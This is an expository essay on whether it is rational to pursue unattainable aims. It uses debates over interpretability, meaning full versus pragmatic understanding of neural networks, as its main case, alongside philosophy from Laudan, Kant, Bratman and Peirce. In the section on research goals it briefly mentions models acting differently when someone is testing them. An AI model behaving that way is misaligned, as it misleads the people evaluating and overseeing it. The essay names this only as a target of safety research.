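# Pursuing unattainable aims, and choosing research goals in AI interpretability

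## Aims, impossibility and the inner workings of neural networks

A neural network is a computer program that learns its abilities from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained AI models and why they behave as they do. Some researchers in this field set out to understand every computation in a neural network, but many of them now doubt that anyone can. Should they keep pursuing an aim they may never achieve?

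In December 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the team had dropped the aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Within days, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended full understanding as a goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call the two programmes pragmatic and ambitious interpretability.

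The question of whether to pursue unattainable aims is much older than neural networks. People work towards perfect justice or the whole truth, though few expect to achieve them. Edvardsson Björnberg (2008) reports in *Utopian Goals* that the usual advice is to set realistic goals, because it is unreasonable to adopt a goal that nobody can achieve and that doesn't help people choose what to do. Governments adopt such goals anyway, including Sweden's aim of zero road deaths. Whether this is a mistake depends on what obstacle they face, how sure anyone can be that it blocks the goal, and what the goal is for.

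### What puts an aim out of reach

Political philosophers have thought harder than most about what counts as impossible, because they often reject one another's proposals as infeasible. In *Understanding Political Feasibility*, Lawford-Smith (2012) distinguishes hard constraints, which make an outcome impossible, from soft constraints, which only make it less likely.

Logic sets the strictest limits on what can be achieved. A party can never give every citizen more than the average income, however much money or goodwill it has, because an average cannot be lower than all the numbers that go into it. An engine that runs forever without fuel involves no such contradiction, but the laws of physics forbid it, so waiting will not make it possible either.

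Waiting or hiring more people may help when the obstacle is a practical limit of time, resources or mental ability. Lawford-Smith imagines a vineyard where the only person nearby cannot pick all the grapes before they rot, however hard she works. A fruit-pickers' union could do it easily. Limits of budget or workforce are hard constraints too, but they apply to a particular agent at a particular time. Somebody who speaks no Portuguese cannot hold a conversation in it this afternoon, but can still enrol in a class. A claim of practical impossibility is therefore incomplete until it names an agent and a date. For example, the claim that nobody can understand all of a neural network might refer to one person reading unaided, or to a large team working for twenty years with software that does most of the reading. A limit on the lone reader need not apply to the team.

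Other aims are possible but very unlikely to succeed. One of Lawford-Smith's examples is socialist reform in a capitalist economy, where the existing system and people's support for it make success less likely but don't rule it out. As *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* points out, people often call something infeasible because money or political will is lacking, even though it is in some sense possible.

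Lawford-Smith defines feasibility in two ways. Let O be an outcome and A an action that some agent could take. O is feasible in the yes-or-no sense if at least one such action gives it a nonzero chance, so that P(O | A) > 0. Its degree of feasibility is P(O | A) for the action that gives O its highest chance. Other people's reluctance counts against feasibility but the agent's own does not, so a researcher's unwillingness to try does not show that an aim is infeasible.

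Lawford-Smith adds that an outcome with zero feasibility is never worth pursuing. In the formulas, O is the whole outcome, so partial success at a strictly unattainable aim may still be worth pursuing. Picking half the grapes, for example, is a different outcome from picking them all, with its own probability and value. An agent with no chance of achieving the whole may still have a very good chance of achieving a large part. Edvardsson and Hansson (2005), in *When is a goal rational?*, call an aim approachable if an agent can realise it to some degree, even if never fully.

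### Known and suspected impossibility

Someone who sets out to read every book in a large national library can work out with simple arithmetic that the aim is unattainable. One book a day for eighty years comes to about 29,000 books, and the library holds millions.

A gardener who wants to be rid of bindweed for good suspects that she never will be, because it has come back every spring for ten years and her neighbours report the same. But she has no proof, so complete success still has some probability for her, perhaps a small one. Another season's digging might change both the garden and her estimate of that probability. The reader, by contrast, can count only on the value to him of the books he finishes.

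Interpretability is in the gardener's position. Gao concedes that fully understanding neural networks "might not even be possible." One commenter under the post went further and called full human understanding of an AI system unattainable, because such systems take in much of the world's detail and no human can hold all of it. This argument from the limits of the human mind is serious, but it does not rest on logic or physics and is not a proof. Nanda's team, which gave up the aim, writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it cannot rule out success for more ambitious goals, given time and investment.

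Nobody has shown that the aim is attainable either. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say they think the field's success depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that humans can understand the generalising algorithms that neural networks learn (those that also work on new cases). If the conjecture is false, humans will be unable to understand some of what networks do, however hard they try. Even if it is true, it may not be enough for a complete understanding, since a network can also memorise details that follow no general algorithm.

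### Target, direction and standard

How much it matters that an aim is impossible depends on how the aim is used. An aim can be a target, as a summit is for a climber who means to stand on it, and the attempt either succeeds or fails. It can be a direction, as north is for a walker who wants to be further north by evening but doesn't expect to reach the pole. It can also be a standard, as a page without errors is for a proofreader, who can rank a page with two mistakes above a page with nine without having to believe that any long book has ever been free of them.

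Impossibility undermines an aim most when the aim serves as a target. A climber who wants only to reach the summit has no reason to climb once she knows it is unreachable. An unattainable aim can still serve as a direction if the agent can get closer to it and can tell which way leads closer. Edvardsson and Hansson call these requirements approachability, which concerns what the agent can do, and evaluability, which concerns what the agent can know. A standard requires even less, since it only has to be clear enough to compare things with, and nobody has to be moving towards it.

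The same stated aim can have all three meanings, which causes a good deal of confusion. A laboratory that declares complete understanding as its aim may be promising to achieve it, using it to guide research, or judging its results against it. An objection to the promise does not apply to a group that uses the aim only as a guide. It is also easy for a laboratory to promise complete understanding when asking for money, then say the aim was only a guide when asked for results.

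Nanda's team separates the direction of research from its target. Its researchers first choose a North Star to set the direction, for instance that models should stop acting differently when someone is testing them. They then choose a proxy task as the target. This is a measurable task on today's models, such as suppressing that behaviour in one existing model. If the task stops tracking the North Star, they are to adjust or replace it, so the North Star also serves as a standard for judging the task.

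### What is inside a neural network

A network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes for pieces of words, and passes them through layers of small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the total. One common rule replaces any negative total with zero, so that a neuron with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on produces

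output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …).

The weights w₁, w₂ and so on, also called parameters, stay fixed once training is over. The outputs of the neurons, called activations, change with every input. Training consists of showing the network examples and repeatedly nudging the weights in whatever direction reduces its errors. Developers design this procedure, but as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they do not design the mechanisms it produces, and in almost all cases do not understand them.

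Some neurons stand for roughly one thing, but many others respond strongly to several concepts that have nothing obvious in common. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Most work has therefore moved from single neurons to features, which are patterns of activity, often spread over many neurons, that stand for something such as a topic or a grammatical role. Barez and colleagues say that a feature's activity should predict the presence of its concept, and that changing the activity should change the behaviour that goes with the concept. A popular but unconfirmed explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

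A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together produce a particular behaviour. Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablation. They switch a part off, by setting its activation to zero or to its average value, and see what changes. If the behaviour disappears, the part mattered. If they switch off everything outside the circuit and the behaviour survives, the circuit is enough to produce it. These tests measure an explanation's faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what the network computes. They can miss an important part, because other parts sometimes compensate when it is switched off.

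To find features in the first place, researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the first. It takes the list of activations at one place in the model, h, and converts it into a much longer list, z, in which nearly every entry is zero. From z it then builds a copy of the original, ĥ. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …).

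The first term measures the error in the copy. The second penalises the use of features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ideally, each entry of z represents one recognisable thing, and a person or a language model can propose a name for it by looking at the inputs that activate it most. The method has produced millions of features from large models, but the copies are not exact, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features may play no causal part in what the model does.

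### Why knowing every weight is not understanding

Anyone who has a network's weights can calculate its response to any input. But having the weights does not by itself answer questions about inputs nobody has tried, or explain why the network responds as it does. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. Running the network and recording its output does not meet this definition, because it uses no knowledge of the mechanisms.

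The best evidence for this gap comes from very small networks. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of such networks, as test cases for ambitious interpretability. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights and are trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

The task is manageable for a network with 10 weights and a sequence of two numbers. The researchers divided the possible inputs into six regions, in each of which the network follows one simple formula, and compared the formulas. They worked out, without running any examples, that the network should err about once in 13,000 tries, very close to the rate they measured. They could also write down, by hand, 10 weights with which the network never errs.

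That method does not carry over to deeper networks. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the list of checks soon becomes longer than the list of weights it is supposed to explain. ARC does not count such a list as understanding.

The network that the researchers could not fully explain has 432 weights and 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input, and gives the right position 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out what five of the neurons do. For example, one holds roughly the largest positive number seen up to the previous step, and another holds the amount by which the newest number exceeds it. Most of the other eleven have dense connections and could not be explained in the same way, and the partial explanation was not enough to predict the network's accuracy adequately. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. In *Miniature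 mathematical mysteries*, a talk given in August 2026, Hilton (2026) still described networks of this size as remarkably challenging to interpret in full.

ARC's test is strict. To pass it, one must deduce an estimate of the network's accuracy from its structure, and the estimate must be at least as good as one could get by running examples with the same amount of computation. ARC reserves the words "full understanding" for something harder still. Anyone content with a rough account of the 432-weight network already has one. Failure so far, like ten springs of bindweed, is evidence of difficulty, not of impossibility. But large language models have billions of weights, and ARC's researchers think that fully understanding networks with a few hundred will probably have to become fairly easy before anyone fully understands a language model.

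## Arguments that it is irrational to pursue the impossible

Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science, thought it irrational to keep pursuing an aim that has been proved unattainable. In *Science and Values* (1984), he tried to show that scientists can argue rationally about the aims of science as well as about its theories and methods. Cíntora (1999), in *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims*, shows why this matters with the example of a creationist who makes agreement with Genesis the aim of science. If one aim is as good as another, nobody can object when he rejects geology.

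Laudan's main test for an aim is that it must not be utopian. An aim is utopian if nobody can achieve it, if nobody can say clearly what it is, or if nobody could tell that they had achieved it. His book gives two arguments for this test, one about means and one about recognizing that an aim has been achieved. A much older argument, which starts with Aristotle, is about what a person can intend.

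### No means

The argument about means is the simplest.

1. To pursue an aim rationally is to take steps that one has good reason to think will bring it about.
2. No steps will bring about an impossible aim.
3. So nobody who knows that an aim is impossible can rationally pursue it.

Laudan thinks it is close to common sense that pursuing the impossible is irrational. He writes that people who earnestly attempt "what we have very strong reasons for believing to be impossible" strike us as bizarre, if not pathological. One of his examples is a person who wants to be in two places at once.

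Laudan sorts utopian aims into three kinds. An aim is demonstrably utopian if logic or the laws of nature rule it out. His example is infallible knowledge, because a law of physics covers every case there will ever be and scientists can check only some of them. An aim is semantically utopian if its supporters can neither define it nor point to clear examples. Laudan puts simplicity and elegance in this group. An aim is epistemically utopian if it is clear and may be achievable, but its supporters can't tell whether they have achieved it. Laudan thinks truth is such an aim, because we can say exactly what it would be for a theory to be true but have no idea how to find out whether any theory is. Since he also thinks that science is rational, he concludes that it does not aim at truth.

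Vagueness is the easiest of these faults to fix. Iranzo (1995), in *Epistemic Values in Science*, notes that "simplicity" can mean few kinds of entity, few basic principles or few adjustable parameters. If scientists disagree about which they mean, they can split the aim into several and judge each separately. ARC does something similar with neural networks when it separates its accuracy test from "full understanding". Iranzo also warns against calling an aim utopian just because no theory has achieved it yet.

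The numbered argument applies only to demonstrably utopian aims, and Cíntora finds Laudan's account of them ambiguous. Laudan condemns an aim in one place if "we can conceive of no actions that would be apt to promote it", and in another if it "cannot possibly be achieved". These tests differ because people can promote an aim they cannot achieve. For example, human frailty probably makes perfect social justice unachievable, but a government still promotes it by abolishing forced labour.

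The argument fails because no single reading of "bring about" makes both premises true. A nurse may want to rid a ward of infection while knowing that some will always remain. If "bring about" means achieve in full, premise 2 is true, but premise 1 is too strict, because it implies that she is irrational to wash her hands. If it means bring nearer, premise 1 is reasonable, but premise 2 is false of her aim and of any other aim that people can approach.

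Cíntora concedes that it may be irrational to pursue an aim that nobody can achieve or even approach, but he thinks such aims are rather uncommon. Laudan's best example, being in two places at once, is one of them, since a person cannot do it to a slight degree. Perpetual motion is less clear, because whether engineers can approach it depends on what they want. They can make a wheel spin for longer by reducing friction, but this brings them no nearer to a machine that gives out more energy than it takes in.

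In a shorter version of the paper, given at the World Congress of Philosophy, Cíntora also accuses Laudan of confusing the difficult with the impossible. His example is a Soviet dissident of the 1950s who struggled for political freedom with almost no chance of success. Soviet psychiatrists considered such people insane because they would not adapt, and Cíntora thinks Laudan would have to agree with the psychiatrists.

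This is only partly fair. Laudan defines demonstrably utopian aims in terms of logic and the laws of nature, and political freedom in Moscow violated neither. But in his remark about pathological conduct, he mentions only strong reasons for believing that something is impossible, and a sensible Muscovite in 1952 had many. In Lawford-Smith's terms, the dissident faced soft constraints, which can give way, as they did when the Soviet state collapsed in 1991.

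Freedman (2006), in *Normative Naturalism and Epistemic Relativism*, argues that Laudan cannot simply make dropping unrealizable aims part of the meaning of "rational". As a naturalist, Laudan wants to learn the rules of good science by studying what scientists do and what works, not by reflecting on concepts. He would therefore have to derive the rule against unrealizable aims from the history of science, like any other rule. He admits that scientists have sometimes abandoned aims for reasons other than their being unrealizable. He also believes that the aims of science change over time, so he can hardly assume that the rules for choosing them stay fixed.

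Freedman thinks it would be a bad definition anyway. Some people work for world peace or an end to poverty, and others resolve never to fight with their mothers. They may be bound to fail, but we don't normally call them irrational.

This seems right so far, but Freedman goes on to suggest that a worthwhile aim can make it rational to do anything that attempts to promote it, which is too generous. Somebody who buries a written wish for world peace in the garden is attempting to promote a worthwhile aim, but doing so is still silly. The peace campaigner is sensible because campaigning might lead to less war. Most of Freedman's other examples also involve aims that people can get closer to. Freedman even defends the aim of being in two places at once, by pointing to a physicist who does serious research on time travel. But that physicist does not know that time travel is impossible, and does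 the research partly to find out.

### Does the striving justify itself?

Cíntora also argues that people who strive after ideals may gain lasting self-respect from the effort. This defence would work even for someone who never got any nearer to their ideal. His most extreme example is St Simeon Stylites, who lived on top of a tall column in fifth-century Syria for decades in search of salvation. Simeon's contemporaries admired him for it, and Cíntora argues that their esteem and Simeon's self-respect could make even such a life rational.

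Robert Nozick offers a way to fit this into decision theory. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) he proposes that the value of an act A is a weighted sum:

DV(A) = w₁·CEU(A) + w₂·EEU(A) + w₃·SU(A).

CEU is the good that an act can be expected to cause, and EEU is the good that it would be evidence of. SU is symbolic utility, Nozick's term for the value an act has because of what it stands for. Somebody who stays loyal to a lost cause may change nothing, but her loyalty can still matter to her as an expression of who she is. If an aim is known to be impossible, the prospect of achieving it adds nothing to CEU or EEU, but SU can still be large.

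This helps to explain why people admire idealists, but it is a weaker defence of any particular aim. Simeon would have earned the same esteem for any aim his neighbours revered, whether or not it made sense. As Cíntora notes, he would also have lost that esteem if they had thought he was on his pillar to gain it. Nozick's formula also doesn't limit what an act can stand for, so symbolic utility could excuse almost any hopeless project.

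Cíntora makes a better argument when he asks what should replace an ideal. Someone who gives up on perfect self-knowledge because it is impossible needs a lesser aim, but any cut-off for how much self-knowledge is enough looks arbitrary, so people keep aiming at the ideal.

They could instead aim only for more than they have now, which is attainable and needs no cut-off. But a person who wants only to know herself better than she did yesterday may succeed within hours. If she then sets herself the same task every day, it is hard to see how her conduct differs from pursuing the ideal. Cíntora has therefore shown that the modest aim is either too easy or much the same as pursuing the ideal, but not that anyone must aim at perfection.

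### No recognition

Nothing in logic or physics prevents a theory from being true, so the argument about means does not apply to truth as an aim. Laudan instead objects to this aim because nobody could tell whether a theory is true.

1. To pursue an aim rationally, people must be able to tell whether they have achieved it or are getting closer.
2. Nobody can tell whether a scientific theory is true, or closer to the truth than the theory it replaced.
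3. So nobody can rationally pursue true theories.

The concession in "or are getting closer" is Laudan's own. In a passage that Iranzo quotes, he asks for some way of telling that people have reached a goal or that it "is coming closer to realization". An aim can therefore pass his test even if we could not tell that we had achieved it, as long as we could tell that we were making progress. Elsewhere he is stricter, and calls it irrational to adopt a goal whose achievement we could not recognise. The stricter test would make many sensible projects irrational. For example, a doctor who wants to cure a patient of cancer may never be certain that the last malignant cell has gone.

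Laudan supports premise 2 with examples from history. Many theories predicted well and later turned out to be wrong about what the world contains, such as the theory that light travels through an invisible ether. Predictive success is therefore a poor sign of truth. It is still some evidence, however, and Cíntora asks how reliable Laudan's criterion has to be. Hardly any aim will meet the standard if the criterion must be infallible, but if a fallible one is enough, scientists have several, including the agreement of independent investigators. Scientists can judge even more reliably that a theory is false.

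Sankey (2001) describes scientific realists as holding that the methods of science promote truth. On this view, indirect and fallible evidence that the methods lead toward truth is enough, and nobody needs to see directly that a theory is true. Laudan would answer that the same methods led scientists to accept the ether. The realist can reply that they also led scientists to reject it, though this is better evidence that science corrects its mistakes than that its present theories are true.

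The argument also counts against the more modest aims preferred by critics of truth as an aim. Bas van Fraassen, another philosopher of science, holds that science aims at empirical adequacy, meaning that everything a theory says about observable things is true. Lyons (2005), in *Toward a Purely Axiological Scientific Realism*, points out that this amounts to empirical perfection. The theory must be right about observable events next century and in other galaxies, so nobody will ever confirm its empirical adequacy either.

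Laudan proposes that science aims to solve problems. This aim does better because scientists can often tell when they have solved one. But Lyons objects that nothing is a problem except in relation to some aim. It is unclear, for example, why a contradiction between two successful theories should bother anyone who doesn't care about truth. Laudan could reply that contradictions get in the way of prediction, and sometimes they do. But quantum mechanics and general relativity have conflicted for decades, and physicists still want to resolve the conflict even though each theory predicts very well in its own domain.

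Lyons accepts that truth may be impossible to recognise but tries to show that it can still steer research. In his version, scientists seek more of the truths that show up in successful predictions. Whenever they get them, predictions must become more accurate and contradictions fewer, and the new theory must be at least as testable, broad and simple (in three senses) as the old one. Scientists can check these conditions. A change that fails any of them was not a step towards the aim, so scientists have a reason to drop methods that keep producing such changes.

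A false theory can meet all seven conditions, so meeting them proves nothing. But it does count as evidence. Let A stand for a change of theory that achieves the aim, and C for one that meets the conditions. Since A cannot happen without C,

P(A | C) = P(A) / P(C).

If a change had a 10% chance of achieving the aim, and half of all changes meet the conditions, then learning that this one meets them raises the chance to 20%. The signal is faint, and it depends on the 10%, which we might put much lower in light of Laudan's history. But premise 2, that there is no signal at all, is too strong unless the chance was zero to begin with.

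Checking for failure also helps people pursue aims they cannot describe. Cíntora calls this a via negativa, which means approaching something by removing what it is not. For example, we can become wiser by avoiding foolishness, even without a definition of wisdom. Karl Popper recommended approaching truth in the same way, by eliminating errors. His student Joseph Agassi took up the general question in his essay *On Pursuing the Unattainable*.

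The American pragmatist Richard Rorty objected to truth as an aim on different grounds. He argued that it adds nothing to the aim of having justified beliefs. "I cannot bypass justification and confine my attention to truth," he writes in *Is Truth a Goal of Inquiry?* (1998). If I doubt one of my beliefs, I can only look for more reasons for and against it. Someone who wants true beliefs will therefore do the same things as someone who wants justified ones, so Rorty sees no point in calling truth a separate aim.

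An example in *Pragmatism, Truth, and Inquiry* (2005) shows that this argument is too quick. An ancient archer tries to hit bull's-eyes and to please the goddess Diana. If Diana doesn't exist, the archer has only one real aim, whatever she believes. If Diana exists and likes only bull's-eyes, the archer has two aims, though she would shoot in exactly the same way. So the same conduct doesn't prove that there is only one aim. Rorty needs to add that truth is like the nonexistent Diana. He does think something like this, since he holds that calling "snow is white" true is just saying that snow is white, and that there is no further property for inquiry to aim at.

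Checking whether a belief is justified doesn't always involve the same conduct as checking whether it is true, either. In another example from the same paper, Homer believes that Bart has been arrested. Marge has to ask about Homer's reasons to learn whether his belief is justified, but she has to find out about Bart to learn whether it is true. She might discover that Homer was hallucinating and that Bart is in jail anyway.

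Rorty could reply that he was talking about what I should believe now, and when I examine my own beliefs, asking whether they are true does tend to amount to asking whether they are justified. But over time, wanting the truth and wanting only justification can lead people to act differently. Rorty thinks a belief is justified if it meets the standards of some audience, so somebody who wanted only justification could look for an audience that is easier to satisfy, which somebody who wanted the truth would have no reason to do.

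Olsson (2015), in *Engel vs. Rorty on Truth*, grants Rorty that a person with a well-justified belief cannot tell from the inside whether it is also true. But he rejects the principle he thinks Rorty relies on. According to this principle, if someone who had reached one of two goals could not tell which one it was, the goal that gives clearer directions is always the more rational one to pursue. Olsson replies that goals also have to motivate people, and that truth may do this better than justification.

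Olsson's main counterexample targets a similar principle that he finds in Charles Peirce, one of the founders of pragmatism. According to this principle, if we couldn't tell which of two goals we had achieved, the less demanding one is always more rational. For example, an inspector might have an unreliable meter that shows whether a pollutant exceeds a safe limit, and no other instrument can check it. She could aim to use the meter and get the right answer, or aim merely to use the meter. Afterwards she couldn't tell which goal she had achieved. Olsson still thinks getting the right answer may be the more rational goal, because it is more inspiring.

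He gives no evidence about how much inspiration either goal provides, and inspiration seems a weak basis for the case. A better reason is that the two goals lead to different conduct along the way, even though nobody could tell them apart at the end. An inspector who wants the right answer will clean the meter and take a second reading, while one who only wants to use the meter can go home after the first.

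Olsson suggests keeping both truth and justification as goals, with truth to motivate inquiry and justification to guide it from day to day. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gives similar roles to its North Star and its proxy tasks.

### No intention

Some people may feel that all this misses something more basic. How can anyone even try to do what she knows she cannot do?

1. To pursue an aim is to intend to achieve it.
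2. It is irrational to intend to do something while believing that one will not do it.
3. Anyone who knows that an aim is impossible believes that she will not achieve it.
4. So it is irrational for her to pursue it.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (III.2), Aristotle distinguishes wishing from choosing. We can wish for impossible things, such as immortality, but anyone who claimed to choose them would look foolish. We can also wish for things that do not depend on us, such as a particular athlete's victory, but we choose only what we think we can bring about ourselves. In the next chapter he adds that people who are working out how to do something give up when they run into an impossibility, such as needing money that they cannot get.

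This supports the argument less than it seems to, because Aristotle also says that wish is mainly about ends and choice about means. We wish to be healthy, and we choose the things that will make us healthy. So a person can wish for perfect health, know that nobody has it, and choose to walk to work. She would be foolish only if she thought she could choose perfect health the way she chooses the walk.

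The philosopher Michael Bratman accepts premise 2. He thinks of intentions as parts of plans, and a plan is no use if it can't succeed given what the planner believes. If I believe that the last train has been cancelled, I can't sensibly plan my evening around catching it. I can rationally intend to catch a train without being sure that I will, but not if I believe that I won't. It must also be possible for me to carry out all my intentions together.

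But Bratman thinks that people can aim at something without intending to achieve it. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) he imagines a player with two video games, one for each hand. In each game she steers a missile towards a target that is hard to hit. The games are linked, so if she hits either target, both games end. If she is about to hit both at once, both games shut down and she hits neither. She knows all this and plays both anyway, because it gives her a better chance of hitting one of the targets.

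Arithmetic shows she may well be right. If each hand has an independent chance p of success, and the link works in the worst way for her, so that she gets nothing whenever both hands would have succeeded, then her chance of hitting a target with two hands is 2p(1 − p). This is higher than p, her chance with one hand, whenever p is less than a half. If p is 0.3, her chance is 42% with two hands and 30% with one.

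Suppose the player hits target 1 in just the way she was trying to. If she intended to hit it, she must also have intended to hit target 2, since she treated the two exactly alike. But she knew she could not hit both, so these intentions would be inconsistent and she would be irrational. She isn't irrational, because she chose the best way to play. Bratman concludes that she was aiming at each target but did not intend to hit either one in particular. She can consistently intend to hit one or the other.

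Hugh McCann objected that if it is irrational to intend to hit both targets, it is just as irrational to try for both. But trying for both can give a better chance of hitting one than trying for only one, even when the two attempts cannot both succeed. A plan that cannot succeed, by contrast, gives the planner no basis for further plans. If Bratman is right, premise 1 is false, and the rule against intending the impossible does not automatically apply to aiming at it.

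His example does not quite settle the matter, however, because the player can hit either target. She can't hit both, but she isn't trying to do that. We need to change the game to test a case where a single aim is impossible.

Suppose first that somebody has unplugged one of the joysticks and the player knows it. She can still move it, but she can only wish for a result, not aim at one.

In another version of the game, the joystick is plugged back in and a shield covers the exact centre of the target, so no missile can hit it. Missiles score more points the closer they land to the centre. A player who knows that the shield makes a hit impossible should still steer for the centre. She intends to land as close as she can, not to hit it, and for that she needs to know where the centre is.

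In the final case, the screen and the scoreboard are off. The missile still lands nearer to the centre or further from it, but the player can't tell which, so she can't correct her steering. Aiming at the centre is as useless to her as it was when the joystick was unplugged.

The arguments of Laudan and his allies work against aims that people cannot approach, like that of the player with the dead joystick, and against aims that give no sign of progress, like that of the player with the dark screen. They do not work against aims like the shielded target, even though nobody can hit it. Perfect justice looks more like the shielded target than like the other two cases. Truth may too, if the faint signals that scientists get from their failures and successes are enough to guide them.

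## How an unattainable ideal can guide inquiry

The player who steers for a shielded target can see where its centre is, but nobody has seen a complete science or a perfectly just society, so it is less clear how these ideals could guide anyone's work. Immanuel Kant gave the classic answer in an appendix to the Transcendental Dialectic, part of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781).

### Kant's imaginary point

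Kant argues in the *Critique* that people can know only what they could in principle experience. They still form ideas of things they could never experience, such as the soul, the world as a whole and God. Kant traces these ideas to a single demand, that everything we know should form one system connected by laws, though nobody will ever finish such a system.

We can use an idea of this kind constitutively, taking it to describe a real object and drawing conclusions about that object, or regulatively, taking it as a rule for how to go on investigating. Kant rejects the first use but thinks inquiry would not be coherent without the second.

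He compares the idea to an imaginary focal point. When you look into a mirror, the light seems to come from objects behind the glass. Nothing is there, but the illusion lets you see what is behind your back. In the same way, scientists can direct separate lines of research towards a point where they would all meet, although that point lies beyond anything scientists could experience.

Kant's best example comes from astronomy. Astronomers first took the orbits of the planets to be circles and then found that the planets stray from them. They looked for a law that connected these deviations, rather than just listing them planet by planet, and arrived at the ellipse. Comets strayed even further from circles, so astronomers assigned them parabolas, which are closely related to ellipses. The relationship between the curves led astronomers to a single cause for all these motions, gravitation. The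 real history was more complicated, but Kant's version makes it easy to see what the ideal of a single system contributes.

The ideal of a single system leads astronomers to ask what the orbits have in common, a question that somebody content with a list of orbits has no reason to ask. It also helps them choose between answers, because one law for planets and comets is better than a separate rule for each, even if both fit the observations equally well. Once they have such a law, they can recognize a comet that fits no known curve as a gap in the system rather than just another entry in a list.

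Finally, the ideal gives astronomers a reason to keep investigating. Kant writes that after finding gravitation, they tried to use it to explain every remaining deviation. By the end of the nineteenth century, astronomers knew of one that Newton's theory didn't explain. Mercury's orbit turns faster than the theory allows, by about 43 seconds of arc per century, or roughly a hundredth of a degree. Anyone who thought Newton's theory was final could have ignored this discrepancy. In 1915 Einstein explained it with a new theory of gravity.

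Astronomers did all this without a finished system. They only had to compare what they had with a rough description of one, with few laws and no exceptions. Kant makes a similar point about chemistry. Nobody finds perfectly pure water in nature, but chemists need the concept of it to work out how much water contributes to what they observe.

### Mistaking the ideal for a fact

Kant describes two errors that people make when they treat a regulative idea as a fact about the world. The first, which he calls lazy reason, is to stop looking for causes, as a naturalist does who explains the shape of a mountain range only by God's wisdom. The second, perverse reason, is to decide beforehand what order nature must have and force the observations to fit. For nearly two thousand years, for example, most astronomers mistook an ideal of simple motion for a fact. They believed that heavenly bodies must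 move in circles, and when observations of the planets didn't fit, they added more circles.

An anatomist who assumes that every organ has some use can avoid both errors. She keeps looking for each organ's use, and if an organ turns out to have none, she will at least have learned how it works. But looking takes time, so Kant is too optimistic when he concludes that research guided by such ideals "can never be harmful". Einstein spent about the last thirty years of his life searching, without success, for a theory that would unite gravity and electromagnetism. Kant himself admits that one of his principles, that between any two kinds of thing there is always a third, does not specify how far to carry the search.

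Kant also noticed that researchers may follow opposite ideals. Some naturalists look for the common kind behind every difference, while others keep dividing kinds into smaller ones. Kant thinks they mostly differ in what they are looking for, though they believe they disagree about nature. "Everything is one" and "everything is different" contradict each other as claims about the world, but they work well together as rules for research, because the first discourages people from inventing kinds and the second discourages them from lumping things together carelessly.

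Kant wavers on whether anyone can follow an ideal without believing something about the world. He says that we must look for one fundamental power from which all the powers of the mind come, but need not assert that it exists. Soon afterwards he asks what right we would have to look for unity if nature might not contain any, and he concludes that we have to presuppose that nature has unity. Scholars still disagree about what he meant. Gava (2022) reports that some interpreters take Kant's regulative ideas to be propositions that we know are false, while others reject this for at least some of the ideas.

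The first reading would make the search hard to justify. A scientist who knew that nature had no unity at all would be like the player with the unplugged joystick. But she doesn't need to know, or even believe, that the unity exists.

### Hope, disappointment and aiming too high

Charles Peirce thought that the hope of reaching the truth was enough to guide inquiry. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), he defined truth as the opinion on which all investigators are fated to agree in the end. This sounds like a doubtful prediction, since the evidence about many past events has vanished for good. By 1893 he was more cautious, writing that we cannot be sure investigators will ever settle any given question, and that we are entitled only to hope they will settle the ones they are working on.

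A detective who is certain that nobody can solve a case has no reason to interview another witness. Hoping to solve it gives her a reason, even if she doesn't believe that detectives can solve every case. Peirce's hope likewise applies to one question at a time and doesn't require anyone to expect a finished science, so it is much more modest than Kant's presupposition.

Peirce also warned against declaring that something can never be known. In 1835, the French philosopher Auguste Comte had given the chemical composition of the stars as an example of something unknowable, but within thirty years scientists were determining it from starlight. Such cases justify hope when people only suspect that something is impossible, but not when they have proved it.

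The British philosopher Dorothy Emmet extended Kant's idea beyond science in her book *The Role of the Unrealisable* (1994). In its chapter on Kant, *Regulative Ideals* (1994), she asks how people use his ideas, setting aside whether they correspond to anything real. Another chapter, *True Propositions and Truth as a Regulative Ideal* (1994), distinguishes the truth of particular propositions from a more remote Truth with a capital T. The proposition "snow is white" is true if snow is white, which anyone can check by looking. We can know this even if a final and comprehensive Truth about everything is unattainable.

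Emmet also worried that political idealists often expect to realise their ideals and turn to cynicism when they lose that illusion. She thought the cynicism was equally mistaken. Both the enthusiast and the cynic assume that an ideal is worthless unless somebody can realise it.

The American philosopher Nicholas Rescher justifies ideals by their results. According to McConnell's *Review of Ethical Idealism, by Nicholas Rescher* (1989), Rescher compares them to the equator, which is not marked on the ground but is useful for planning a voyage. He gives two reasons why it can be rational to pursue a goal known to be impossible. The pursuit may bring other benefits, as when a commander tries to win a hopeless battle to impress his superiors. It may also lead people to achieve more than they would with a lower goal. A police chief who tries to abolish corruption in his force will not succeed,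 but Rescher thinks he may have to aim at 100% to get 90% of the way.

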